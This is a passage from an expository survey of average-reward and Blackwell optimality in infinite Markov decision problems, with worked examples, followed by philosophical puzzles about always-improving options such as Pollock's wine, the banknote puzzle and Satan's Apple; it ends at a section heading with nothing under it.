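These examples came from Derman's 1966 question of whether Blackwell's guarantee of a stationary optimal policy under discounting also holds for average reward under the same conditions. Maitra's example, the rising-income problem, has no optimal policy of any kind, so the guarantee does not hold for average reward.

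Derman added an example in which an optimal policy exists, but a stationary policy must randomize to be optimal. Restated in rewards, with convenient numbers, the agent draws an income of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each day it collects its income and decides whether to keep it or to spend the next day, unpaid, drawing another. A stationary policy that doesn't randomize either keeps some incomes forever or gives up every income after a day, so its average reward is below 1. If the agent instead gives up the i-th income with probability 2^(−i) each day, it keeps the first for 2 days on average and the tenth for 1,024. Each income then adds one day to the expected time between draws, because the agent draws it with probability 2^(−i) and keeps it for 2^i days on average. The expected time is therefore infinite, the long-run share of days spent on any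 particular income is 0, and the average reward is 1.

Derman left open whether a policy that depends on the date or the past could beat every stationary policy, including randomized ones. Ross's report gives an example in which one does. An agent pays 1 on each day that it is at home and nothing on other days, so it wants its trips to be long. Each day a fair coin decides whether it climbs a level or goes home. At level i it can instead stop tossing the coin and stay there, with a probability of only 2^(−i) of going home each day.

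If the agent always parks at level 1, it is home every 2 days on average. Parking at level 2 raises this to 2.5 days, at level 3 to 2.75 and at level 10 to 2.998. If it never parks, the average is 2 days again. The supremum is 3, and Ross shows that every stationary policy falls short of it. But the agent starts over each time it comes home, so it can park at level 1 for a long stretch of days, at level 2 for a longer stretch and so on, which lowers the average cost to exactly 1/3 a day. Parking is another problem where later is always better and never is worst, but here the agent can reach the supremum because it can park infinitely often, later each time.

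Fisher and Ross (1968) answered Derman's question in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*. According to Hordijk, the new feature of their example is that the agent keeps returning to every state under every stationary policy without coin tosses, and each return takes a finite time on average. In Ross's home-and-parking example, by contrast, an agent that parks at level 3 never sees level 4. Fisher and Ross thus showed that the failure does not depend on parts of the problem that the agent abandons for good.

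### Conditions that bring back a stationary best policy

Finite return times are not enough because they can still be arbitrarily long. Hordijk showed this with a simpler version of the Fisher and Ross example. The agent leaves home for level i with probability 3/4^i. At each level it can toss a coin, as before, or wait with a daily chance of 2^(−i) of going home. If it waits at every level, it returns home every 4 days on average. If it tosses at level 1 and waits from level 2 on, the average rises to 4.75 days, and raising the first waiting level further brings it close to 6. These policies converge to the one that always tosses, but that policy's average return time is only 3 days.

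A stronger condition, named after Wolfgang Doeblin, rules this out. Kadota's version, in *Countable State Markovian Decision Processes Under the Doeblin Conditions* (1979), requires a finite set of states, a number of steps l and a positive probability c such that, from every state, the chance of being in the set l steps later is at least c. Kadota assumes that this holds under each stationary policy, and also that a single bound, valid for all these policies, limits how far the system's behaviour departs in total from its long-run pattern. Some stationary policy is then optimal. Doeblin's condition fails in Hordijk's example because an agent that waits at level 50 has almost no chance of coming home within any fixed number of days.

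Ross used a related condition. If some state exists to which the agent returns within a bounded expected time from anywhere, under the best discounted policies for a sequence of factors approaching 1, then the average Bellman equation has a solution with bounded relative values. An agent that takes the maximizing action every day for n days then collects, in expectation,

n·g + v(start) − expected v(state after n days)

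Any other policy collects at most the value of this expression computed for that policy. If relative values never differ by more than B, the maximizing agent's average after n days is within B/n of g, so it tends to g as n grows. In the machine example B is 7.5, so after 100 days the owner's average is within 0.075 of 5.5. The daily comparison is reliable under these conditions because the value still to be collected cannot grow in proportion to the number of days.

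Ross's home-and-parking example satisfies the equation but not the bound. The cost per day is g = 1/3, and being at level i is worth (2^i + 2)/3 more than being at home. At every level, tossing is the only action that satisfies the equation, so an agent that follows the equation always tosses, but it pays 1/2 a day. Federgruen, Schweitzer and Tijms (1983) allow unbounded relative values in *Denumerable Undiscounted Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rewards*. They obtain a solution to the equation under weaker recurrence conditions, but need a further regularity condition to derive an optimal policy from it.

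Both waiting problems violate Doeblin's condition under the never-acting policy, because an agent that keeps waiting eventually leaves every finite set of days or levels for good. In the rising-income problem, the equation also has no solution. An agent that accepts at level n stays in that state forever, so the equation there requires g = n/(n+1), and no single g satisfies this at every level. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The cash-out problem with the bounded rule violates Doeblin's condition but still has optimal stationary policies, because every policy is optimal.

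Ross proved that an optimal policy exists if rewards are bounded and the agent can return to the starting state from any state. That policy may not be stationary. If the agent in the rising-income problem could give up an accepted income and spend an unpaid day going back to level 1, it could collect at level 1 for one day in the first round, at level 2 for four days in the second, and at level n for n² days in the nth. Its average reward would be 0.77 after ten rounds and 0.97 after a hundred, and it would tend to 1.

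### How much an agent has to remember

When an optimal or near-optimal policy has to be nonstationary, it may not need the full past. Federgruen and colleagues report a general result, due to Derman and Ralph Strauch, that for a fixed starting state the agent loses nothing by choosing its action, possibly at random, from the present state and the day alone. The expected average depends only on how likely each state and action is on each day, and a randomized policy that uses only the state and the day can reproduce those probabilities. In the stay-then-move variant, the agent doesn't need to randomize. It can leave level 1 on day 1, level 2 on day 4, level 3 on day 8 and level 10 on day 64, without counting how often it has collected.

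*Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Mayr and Munday, 2021) studies an agent that maximizes the probability that the limit inferior of the running average in the actual run is at least zero. This goal differs from maximizing the expected average. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the stay-then-move variant turns an average of 1 into this target. The calendar result does not carry over, because two policies can give every state the same probability on every day and still give different probabilities to whole runs. Mayr and Munday determine how much memory optimal and epsilon-optimal policies need for this goal and for the corresponding goals on daily and total rewards. Sometimes the present state is enough, but in other cases the agent needs a step counter, which records how many days have passed, a reward counter, which records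 what it has collected so far, or both.

Bose and Ibsen-Jensen's *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (2024) studies games without chance on infinite graphs. When each position offers finitely many moves, a step counter, in some cases with one extra bit of memory, is enough to win for three variants of the average and total objectives that use the limit superior. For certain total-reward objectives that use the limit inferior, a step counter can fail no matter how much finite memory is added. The choice between the two limits made no difference to the two waiting problems, but in these games it can determine how much memory an agent needs.

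## Criteria that break the ties, from 1962: Blackwell optimality and average overtaking

Average reward gives every cashing date the same score as never cashing. Overtaking distinguishes those policies, but it cannot rank some pairs of reward streams. Jonsson calls average reward "unselective" and overtaking "overselective". In the 1960s mathematicians developed criteria that lie between the two.

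### Averaging the lead

Jonsson's example compares two reward streams. Stream A gives 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and stream B gives an adjustable reward c on day 0 and then repeats stream A a day late. A's running total minus B's is 2 − c after an odd number of days and −c after an even number, so overtaking cannot rank the streams when c is between 0 and 2. Both streams average 1 a day whatever the value of c, so average reward ties them.

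In 1966 Arthur Veinott proposed a criterion that averages the lead over time, now usually called average overtaking. Policy A is at least as good as policy B if

lim inf (1/T) · [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T)] ≥ 0, as T goes to infinity

where D(t) = S_A(t) − S_B(t) is A's lead after t days. The question is how far ahead A is on a typical evening, whereas overtaking asks whether A is ahead on every evening from some day on. In Jonsson's example the lead spends half its time at 2 − c and half at −c, so its average is 1 − c. Average overtaking therefore prefers A exactly when c is below 1. With c = 0.6, A's lead alternates between 1.4 and −0.6 and averages 0.4. Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, proved Veinott's conjecture that finite problems always have a stationary policy that is optimal in this sense.

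The break-even value c = 1 is stream A's average reward. Jonsson states this as a general "compensation principle", under which a payment equal to a stream's average exactly makes up for receiving the stream a day late. Every stream in the cash-out problem averages 0, so by this principle a day's delay needs no compensation.

Average overtaking can rank options that overtaking cannot, but this doesn't help with the waiting problems, where the dates are already completely ranked and there is simply no best one. Under the linear rule, day 11 has a permanent lead of 1 over day 10. The long-run average of that lead is also 1, so the later date still wins.

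### Letting the discount factor approach 1

Blackwell approached the undiscounted case in 1962 as a limit of discounted ones. Write V_A(γ) for the discounted sum that policy A earns. Policy A is 0-discount optimal if, for every rival B and from every starting state,

lim inf [V_A(γ) − V_B(γ)] ≥ 0, as γ approaches 1

Jonsson calls this 1-optimality, and others call it bias optimality. The question is whether a rival keeps any advantage as the discounting fades away. In Jonsson's example, stream B is worth c plus γ times the value of stream A, and stream A is worth 2/(1 − γ²). A's lead is therefore

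V_A(γ) − V_B(γ) = (1 − γ) · 2/(1 − γ²) − c = 2/(1 + γ) − c

which tends to 1 − c, the same number as the average lead. In finite problems 0-discount optimality and average overtaking always select the same policies. With infinitely many states, every average-overtaking optimal policy is 0-discount optimal, but the converse can fail. Flynn, in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, examined how the two come apart when there are countably many states.

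Blackwell optimality is stricter than 0-discount optimality. It requires one policy to be best for every γ above some threshold, so that all sufficiently patient agents could agree on it. At c = 1, Jonsson's two streams tie under 0-discount optimality. But A leads by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is positive for every γ below 1, so only choosing A is Blackwell optimal.

If c is slightly above 1, B is better, but only for very patient agents. With c = 1.01, γ must exceed about 0.980, and with c = 1.001 it must exceed about 0.998. If c is exactly 1, B is never better.

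This sensitivity causes trouble for an agent that must learn its rewards from noisy samples. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) give an example in which one policy earns 2 a day in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and may be 0. The second policy is better if θ is positive, however small, but if θ is 0, the averages tie and the first is better because its immediate reward is larger. The probability that their learning algorithm recommends a wrong policy shrinks to zero, but no statistical test can establish that θ is exactly 0, so the agent can never certify that its recommendation is right.

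### Veinott's series of criteria

Veinott placed these criteria in one series in 1969. For n = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, a policy A is n-discount optimal if, for every rival B and from every starting state,

lim inf (1 − γ)^(−n) · [V_A(γ) − V_B(γ)] ≥ 0, as γ approaches 1

With n = −1, the formula multiplies the lead by 1 − γ, which shrinks it, so only a lead that grows without limit counts. In finite problems, this criterion is average-reward optimality. With n = 0, the formula leaves the lead unchanged. With n = 1, it divides the lead by 1 − γ, which magnifies it, so even a lead that shrinks to zero can count if it shrinks no faster than 1 − γ. Each criterion can therefore detect smaller differences between policies that tie under the previous one. According to *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019), an n-discount optimal policy also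 satisfies all the earlier criteria.

The whole series amounts to comparing lists of numbers. Let ρ be the interest rate that corresponds to the discount factor, so that γ = 1/(1 + ρ). In a finite problem, one can write the discounted value of a stationary policy, when ρ is small, as

a/ρ + b + d·ρ + e·ρ² + …

where a is the average reward. To compare two policies, one compares their values of a, then b if those tie, then d, and so on, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Hordijk and Yushkevich (1999), in *Blackwell optimality in the class of all policies in Markov decision chains*, use this ordering to characterize Blackwell optimal policies. In finite problems, a policy is Blackwell optimal exactly when it is n-discount optimal for every n.

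A finite problem needs only finitely many terms. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) show that when rewards are whole numbers, the number needed grows no faster than the square root of N(1 + log W), where N is the number of states and W is the largest reward in absolute value.

### A payment that stops growing

The cash-out problem needs only finitely many states if the payment stops growing. For example, if the payment on day t is t up to day 10 and stays at 10 on every later day, twelve states are enough: days 0 to 9, "day 10 or later" and "cashed".

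Average reward ties every policy at 0, including never cashing. Under total reward, cashing on day 9 earns 9, cashing on day 10 or later earns 10, and never cashing earns 0. Total reward therefore rules out never cashing but ties day 10 with every later day.

Overtaking gives the same result. The total from cashing on day 10 ends up permanently 1 ahead of the total from cashing on day 9, and 10 ahead of the total from never cashing. It is 10 ahead of the total from cashing on day 11 for only one evening, after which the two are equal, so neither date overtakes the other. The average of that lead also tends to 0.

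Under 0-discount optimality, the lead of day 10 over day 11 is

10γ^10 − 10γ^11 = 10γ^10 · (1 − γ)

Day 10's lead over day 11 is 0.0904 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.999. It tends to 0, so the two dates tie again. 1-discount optimality divides the lead by 1 − γ, which leaves 10γ^10. This is 9.04 at γ = 0.99 and 9.90 at γ = 0.999, and it tends to 10, so day 10 wins. Against a date m days later, the lead divided by 1 − γ tends to 10m, the payment times the days of delay.

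Expanding the discounted value 10/(1 + ρ)^10 gives 10 − 100ρ + … for day 10, and the other policies work the same way:

| Policy | Coefficient of 1/ρ (average reward) | Constant term (total reward) | Coefficient of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash on day 9 | 0 | 9 | −81 |
| Cash on day 10 | 0 | 10 | −100 |
| Cash on day 11 | 0 | 10 | −110 |
| Cash on day 20 | 0 | 10 | −200 |

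The last column equals minus the payment times the number of days waited. Never cashing has the highest entry in that column, but it has already been eliminated on total reward.

Averaging criteria can make the same distinction if we add up the leads instead of averaging them. The sum for day 10 against day 11 is 10, which equals the limit under 1-discount optimality. Sladký proved in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards* that a series of such averaging criteria is equivalent to the discounted series for finite Markov chains.

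Day 10 is also the only Blackwell optimal date to cash. On day 9, the agent should wait if 10γ is more than 9, so for every γ above 0.9 it waits until day 10. It cashes then because the payment has stopped growing.

If the levels in the rising-income problem stopped at 10, a less selective criterion would be enough to rule out delay. An agent that waits a day at level 10 before accepting loses 10/11 and never makes it up. Total reward is infinite either way, but overtaking and 0-discount optimality both rule out the delay. An agent that doesn't discount loses nothing by delaying a one-off payment, so only 1-discount optimality rules out that delay.

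*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to problems in which an agent receives a reward for reaching a goal. It argues that without discounting, the best policy maximizes the chance of success, however many steps it takes, while a Blackwell optimal policy takes the shortest path among those that maximize it. For example, if a ten-step route always succeeds and a two-step route succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the agent prefers the longer one once γ exceeds about 0.987, but it still prefers the ten-step route to an eleven-step route that also always succeeds.

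### Removing the cap

Blackwell proved in 1962 that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Allamigeon and colleagues explain that the discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two such policies either coincide or cross only finitely many times. A finite problem has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so as γ rises toward 1 there is a last crossing, after which the ranking never changes and the best policy stays best.

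The discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore divide into finitely many segments, each with its own best stationary policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). In the capped problem, day 1 is best for γ below 1/2, day 2 from 1/2 to 2/3, day 3 from 2/3 to 3/4, and so on, until day 10 is best from 9/10 up to 1.

Without the cap, no date or level stays best for all discount factors up to 1, so neither waiting problem has a Blackwell optimal policy. Day 10 is best only from 9/10 to 10/11, and day 1,000 only from 0.999 to about 0.999001. In the rising-income problem, level n is best from 1 − 1/n² to 1 − 1/(n+1)². Randomizing does not help, because a randomized policy's score is an average of the scores of the dates it might choose. For most discount factors one date is strictly best, so an optimal policy would have to choose that date with certainty, but the best date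 keeps changing as the discount factor approaches 1.

Under the exponential rule with a cap on day K, the agent should cash at once if γ(1+r) is below 1 and on day K if it is above 1. Without the cap, no date is best when γ(1+r) is above 1.

The cap can also come too late to matter much. If growth stops on day 10 under the bounded rule, the agent waits until then only if γ exceeds 1022/1023, about 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.99 still cashes on day 6. Blackwell's theorem guarantees a threshold below 1 but does not limit how close to 1 it can be. Allamigeon and colleagues report earlier examples, all involving chance, in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold grows roughly like 2^(N/3) with the number of states N. One can find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving the discounted problem with γ above the threshold, but the work increases with 1/(1 − γ).

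A Blackwell optimal policy can exist even with infinitely many states. Hordijk and Yushkevich prove this under a set of conditions, one of which is that the system settles into a long-run pattern under every stationary policy, with a minimum rate common to all policies. Both waiting problems violate this condition, because an agent that never acts keeps moving on and never settles. Hordijk and Yushkevich also use a weaker definition of Blackwell optimality, which lets the threshold for γ depend on the rival policy. This doesn't help here either, because acting on any date is worse than acting on the next for every γ close enough to 1.

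Even with finitely many states, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist if the agent can't observe them. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* gives an example that can be pictured as a broken machine. Each day the agent either repairs it, which earns nothing and fixes a broken machine with probability 1/2, or runs it, which earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The agent never learns whether the machine works or what it has earned. After five days of repairs, running it earns an expected 31/32 a day, and after ten days 1023/1024. One more repair before running the machine for good always earns more in the long run, yet an agent that only repairs earns nothing. The machine has only two hidden conditions, but the agent must act on the probability that it is still broken, which can take infinitely many values.

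No policy in this example is Blackwell optimal. But for any ε, the agent can repair for long enough and then run the machine, which comes within ε of the best average discounted reward for every γ close enough to 1. The paper proves that such policies exist in every finite problem with hidden states. In the example, one policy achieves this for every ε at once. The agent repairs on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs the machine on all other days, so the repairs never stop but take up a vanishing share of its time. Some uncapped waiting problems have near-best policies of the same kind. Under the bounded rule, cashing on day 10 comes within 1/1000 of the best discounted score for every γ close enough to 1. But under the linear rule, the best score grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the score from cashing on any fixed date falls further behind it.

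### Overtaking on the way to a target

Overtaking can produce endless waiting even in a finite problem with a Blackwell optimal policy. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that wants to reach a target state. Two strategies may both be certain to reach it eventually, so the paper compares their probabilities of having reached it by each day. One strategy overtakes another if its probability is strictly higher on every day from some day on. This holds even if the lead shrinks towards zero, though such a lead would not count when comparing running totals of reward. A strategy is overtaking optimal if no other strategy overtakes it, as in Brock's weaker condition.

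Their first example shows how this refines the goal of eventually reaching the target. Action a has an 11 per cent chance of success on every attempt. Action b has a 50 per cent chance on the first attempt and 10 per cent on each later one. Both eventually succeed with probability 1. Action b takes 6 attempts on average and a takes 9.1, and an agent with a discount factor close to 1 chooses b. But the chance of still being unsuccessful shrinks slightly faster under a, and from the 53rd attempt on it is lower than under b. Only a is therefore overtaking optimal, although by the 53rd attempt only about 1 run in 480 is still unsuccessful under either action.

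In another example, the agent has an even chance of success each day. Once only, it may use a boost, which raises the chance to 3/4 for one day and reduces it to zero the next. The chance of success over those two days is 3/4 with or without the boost, so boosting on a fixed day puts the agent ahead for only one evening. If the agent instead tosses a coin each day to decide whether to boost, then on every evening there is some chance that it has just done so. From some day on, it is therefore always ahead of any fixed plan. Another strategy that moves a little of the probability of boosting to later days will be further ahead on late evenings, so no strategy is overtaking optimal.

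Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues then build the randomness into the problem itself, so the agent decides only when to start a lottery that determines, day by day, whether the boost happens. Starting a day later doubles the probability that the boost falls on any given late day. Each starting date is therefore overtaken by the next, and never starting is overtaken by starting at once. With discounting, however, starting at once is best for every γ, and hence Blackwell optimal, because a boost brings part of the chance of success forward by a day, which is worth more the sooner it happens.

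The example depends on exact coincidences between probabilities. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, some stationary strategy without coin tosses overtakes every other stationary strategy.

### What any undiscounted criterion must do

Someone might still hope for a criterion, not yet invented, that picks a best date in the waiting problems without discounting. Jonsson's axioms make it possible to test that hope. He lists five conditions that a selective undiscounted criterion might reasonably satisfy:

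- Monotonicity: raising the reward on some day, and lowering it on none, makes a stream strictly better.
- Anonymity: swapping the rewards of two days makes no difference.
- Consistency: if one stream is strictly better than another whenever both stop on the same day, for every stopping day from some point on, then it is at least as good without the stop.
- Stationarity: delaying two streams by a day and putting the same reward in front of each leaves their ranking unchanged.
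- Translation invariance: adding the same stream to both leaves their ranking unchanged.

Overtaking, average overtaking and 0-discount optimality satisfy all five. Average reward violates monotonicity, because an extra payment on one day doesn't change the average.

Jonsson's Theorem 1 compares only stationary policies, in problems with finitely many states and actions. If a policy is best under a criterion that satisfies the five axioms, it is also best under average overtaking. The converse is false, because overtaking satisfies the axioms and Jonsson's alternating streams show that a policy can be best under average overtaking without being best under overtaking.

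The axioms do not require a criterion to rank every pair of streams. Jonsson cites Luc Lauwers's result that no explicitly definable criterion can satisfy monotonicity and anonymity and also rank every pair of streams of 0s and 1s. But one can require a complete ranking of the streams that stationary policies produce in finite problems. With that requirement and a continuity condition added to the five axioms, average overtaking is the only possible criterion for those streams.

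Theorem 1 does not apply to the two waiting problems, because they have infinitely many states. Even if it did, it would not supply a best policy, since it only describes best policies that exist. But two of the axioms, monotonicity and anonymity, are enough to rule out a best date in the cash-out problem. Cashing on day 11 pays 11. Swapping the rewards of days 10 and 11 gives a stream that pays 11 on day 10, which is just as good by anonymity and better than 10 on day 10 by monotonicity. So cashing on day 11 beats cashing on day 10, and the same argument works for any two neighbouring dates under any of the three growth rules. By monotonicity, cashing on any date with a positive payment is also better than never cashing.

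For the rising-income problem, Jonsson notes that under the five axioms a stream with a higher long-run average always ranks above one with a lower average. Accepting level n+1 therefore ranks above accepting level n, and accepting any level ranks above never accepting.

Any criterion that gives the cash-out problem a best policy without coin tosses must therefore violate monotonicity or anonymity. Discounting violates anonymity, since moving a payment to an earlier day raises the discounted total.

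## Philosophers on the wine that always improves, 1983 onward

Under any criterion that treats all days alike, there is no best day to cash the prize, but the person holding it still has to decide what to do. Philosophers asked what a rational person should do when there is always a better option, and whether someone who ends up with nothing has reasoned badly.

### Pollock's bottle

The American philosopher John Pollock posed the puzzle in "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?", a 1983 article in *Noûs*. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. Pollock's EverBetter Wine never stops improving, and he asks when we should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the passage.

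This is the cash-out problem with pleasure as the payment, and Pollock's wording fits all three growth rules. He was criticizing the standard rule of decision theory, under which an agent always chooses the act with the highest expected value. Each day the drinker can drink the wine or wait. If waiting is valued as highly as the best drink still to come, it is always the better choice, so the drinker never drinks.

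Pollock later explained why he thought the rule was wrong. In *Against Optimality* (2006), he describes an agent who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. The agent could carry the gold, the silver, or both at once, which might break the springs. Of these single acts, carrying both may have the highest expected value. Making two trips would be better still, but that is a plan rather than a single act. Pollock concluded that agents should choose among plans, and that an act is rational if it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

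Comparing whole plans helps the drinker by ruling out never drinking, which is the worst plan. But no plan is best, because for any drinking date a later one is better.

Pollock thought it was normal for every plan to have a better alternative. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery is better than just delivering to the first. Delivering to the first and then recharging is better still, and adding more errands continues the series. The only way to end it is to compare plans for the whole of the robot's existence, which Pollock considered hopeless. An agent that tells situations apart by 300 yes-or-no features would have to plan for 2^300 of them, or about 10^90. The wine is a harder case for him than the robot, because a complete plan for the bottle is just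 a date to drink it, so the plans are easy to list and there is still no best one.

Pollock proposed replacing the standard rule with "locally global planning". The agent merges all the plans it has adopted into a master plan, and judges a new plan by how much it adds to the master plan's expected value. A best master plan may not exist, so the agent should find good ones and "improve them as better ones come along" (Pollock, *Publications* page, 2013), with no fixed end to the search.

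A drinker who adopts the plan "drink on day 10" does better than one with no plan. But changing the date to day 11 improves the master plan, and the drinker has ten days to think of that change. A drinker who always thinks of the next improvement in time never opens the bottle. Pollock had in mind agents such as a planetary rover, which has too much else to compute to keep revising one plan. Under his rule, a drinker opens the bottle only if similarly busy.

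### A trust that does more good next year

In 1995 Cliff Landesman applied the puzzle to a charitable trust. The trustees can spend the fund now, or invest it for another year and do more good with it then. The same is true every year, so trustees who always choose the greater good never help anyone. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) cite this as a realistic variant of the wine puzzle in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*.

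Suppose the fund earns 5 per cent a year and the cost of helping one person rises by 2 per cent a year. Each year of delay then lets the fund help about 2.9 per cent more people. Under this exponential rule, a fund that could help 1,000 people now could help about 18,000 in a hundred years.

Few people would object to a drinker who opens the wine early out of impatience. Trustees have less excuse for impatience, because people they could help next century matter as much as people they could help today. They can, however, take risk into account. If war, fraud or bad investments have more than about a 2.9 per cent chance of destroying the fund each year, the trustees should spend it at once. If the risk is constant and lower than that, the expected number of people helped rises without limit the longer they wait, so no year is best. Rendall's doubt about whether investments keep growing for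 centuries applies here too.

### The numbered banknotes

In both cases the agent gets nothing because it never does the one thing it is supposed to do. Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999) describes an agent that acts every time, always takes the better offer and still ends up with nothing.

A bank has an infinite stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it makes an agent a series of offers. At the nth offer the agent can take one bill from the top of the stack, or it can take 2^(n+1) bills and hand back the lowest-numbered bill it holds, which the bank destroys. The larger option gives the agent a net gain of 3 bills at the first offer and 7 at the second. After ten offers, an agent that always takes the larger option has 4,082 bills, while an agent that always takes the smaller one has 10.

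If the bank makes only finitely many offers, it is always right to take the larger one. But if it makes infinitely many, an agent that always takes the larger offer hands back bill n at the nth offer and so ends up with no bills, while an agent that always takes the smaller offer never hands any back and ends up with infinitely many.

An endless series of offers can finish by a fixed time only if the offers come faster and faster. Arntzenius and colleagues retell the story with a Russian bank that makes its offers at 12:00, 12:30, 12:45 and so on. Each time, the bank hands over ten numbered one-rouble notes and the customer burns the lowest-numbered note in the pile. The customer gains nine roubles at every step but has none at 1:00, because every note has been burned by then.

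The wine problem does not require fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. A drinker who keeps waiting has received nothing on any day, whereas the banknote agent grows richer at every step. If the bank made one offer a day forever, the offers would never be over, and the agent that took the larger ones would be ahead at the end of every day.

The banknote problem also differs from the wine problem in having best policies. An agent that takes the larger offer only finitely many times ends up with infinitely many bills, which is the best possible result. If it takes the larger offer infinitely often, it eventually hands back every bill it has held. So the agent should at some point switch to the smaller offer for good, and the final count is the same whenever it switches. But if we compare the piles after each offer, switching later is always better, as in the wine problem. For example,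 an agent that switches after eleven larger offers stays 4,094 bills ahead of one that switches after ten.

PhilArchive lists two objections from 2000, Myron Pulier's that the puzzle rests on incorrect mathematics and Mark Machina's that it relies on unbounded wealth. Barrett and Arntzenius replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that both had misunderstood the puzzle and supertasks, which are infinitely many acts performed in a finite time. They were right about the mathematics, since the argument needs only the serial numbers. Machina's objection deserves more attention, but a puzzle by Arntzenius and colleagues shows that the same trap can occur with a single apple.

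### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Her first priority is to stay in the Garden, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

Satan tells Eve to consider the pieces one at a time. Whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking piece 1. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple without being expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her anyway and she might as well have the extra piece. The same goes for every other piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled from the Garden.

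Suppose piece n is 1/2^n of the apple. The first n pieces then make up 1 − 2^(−n) of it, which is the bounded rule. The first ten, for example, make up 1023/1024. Taking the first n pieces corresponds to cashing on day n, and taking all of them to never cashing.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Satan's argument fails if Eve must decide about all the pieces at once, though it would work with finitely many pieces. They compare her choice to choosing an outfit. If one pair of trousers goes better than any other with everything in the wardrobe, the best outfit must include it, because any outfit without it could be improved. That reasoning assumes there is a best outfit. Eve has no best set of pieces, so even though adding a piece always helps, that does not mean she should take every piece.

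If Eve decides about the pieces one after another, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can, she might commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, but believes that refusing piece 1 would lead her to refuse the rest and taking it would lead her to take them all, she should refuse it. The hard case is when she is sure that her present choice has no effect on her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled.

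To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should take piece 37, and the others should reason the same way. They conclude that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, rather than because she is irrational. They also reject a separate rule that condemns the whole sequence when every choice in it is right, because a person only ever faces one choice at a time.

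### Is the drinker only unlucky?

This defence does not carry over to the wine, because waiting is right only if the drinker will later drink, whereas taking piece 37 is right whatever Eve does later. A drinker who knows that the bottle will otherwise stay shut should open it today. So on every day that someone who never drinks the wine waits, either their forecast of whether they will drink it later is false or waiting is wrong given that forecast. Being unable to fix a date in advance does not excuse either error.

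Arntzenius and colleagues reach a similar verdict on a puzzle they compare to the wine. A man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell and earn two days in Heaven, after which he returns to Purgatory forever. Each evening in Hell he gets the same offer again, with the days in Heaven adding up, and he always accepts, so he never leaves. They say he reasons incorrectly because he ignores which offers he will accept later. If a day in Heaven is worth 1 and a day in Hell −1, accepting k deals and then leaving is worth k, as under the linear rule, but here never stopping is infinitely bad. With a discount factor of 0.99, and no more offers once he declines, he should accept twenty deals.

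A drinker who wrongly predicts that he will drink the wine later may not be irrational at first, but he is after a thousand mornings of waiting. The same is true of Rendall's generations of savers. In both cases, better forecasting cannot make every choice right, because drinking on day 10 is right only if the drinker would otherwise never have drunk the wine.

In another case from Arntzenius and colleagues, Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the prize, so he is always indifferent and never tempted. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. They say he is irrational only if he could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start and didn't. By that standard, a drinker is also irrational if he could resolve to drink on day 10, with a fair chance of sticking to it, and never does.

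Small slips hurt Eve but help the drinker. If Eve intends to refuse every piece from now on but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. If a drinker always means to wait but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of opening the bottle by accident, they will eventually open it, and their expected reward under the bounded rule is above 0.99.

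Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejected the principle behind the defence of Eve, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that cannot bind themselves. He argued that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A illustrates the difficulty. A trader can charge it a little for each swap until it is back where it started, but poorer. Philosophers often take this as evidence that such preferences are irrational. But the agent could have avoided the loss by binding itself to stop trading, so by the same principle its preferences would not be at fault.

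Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, drew the same comparison with circular preferences. They use "discontinuity at infinity" for cases where each choice in an infinite sequence seems justified, but the sequence converges to a choice worth much less than the limit of the choices' values. The cash-out problem with the bounded rule is one such case.

### Four answers and their objections

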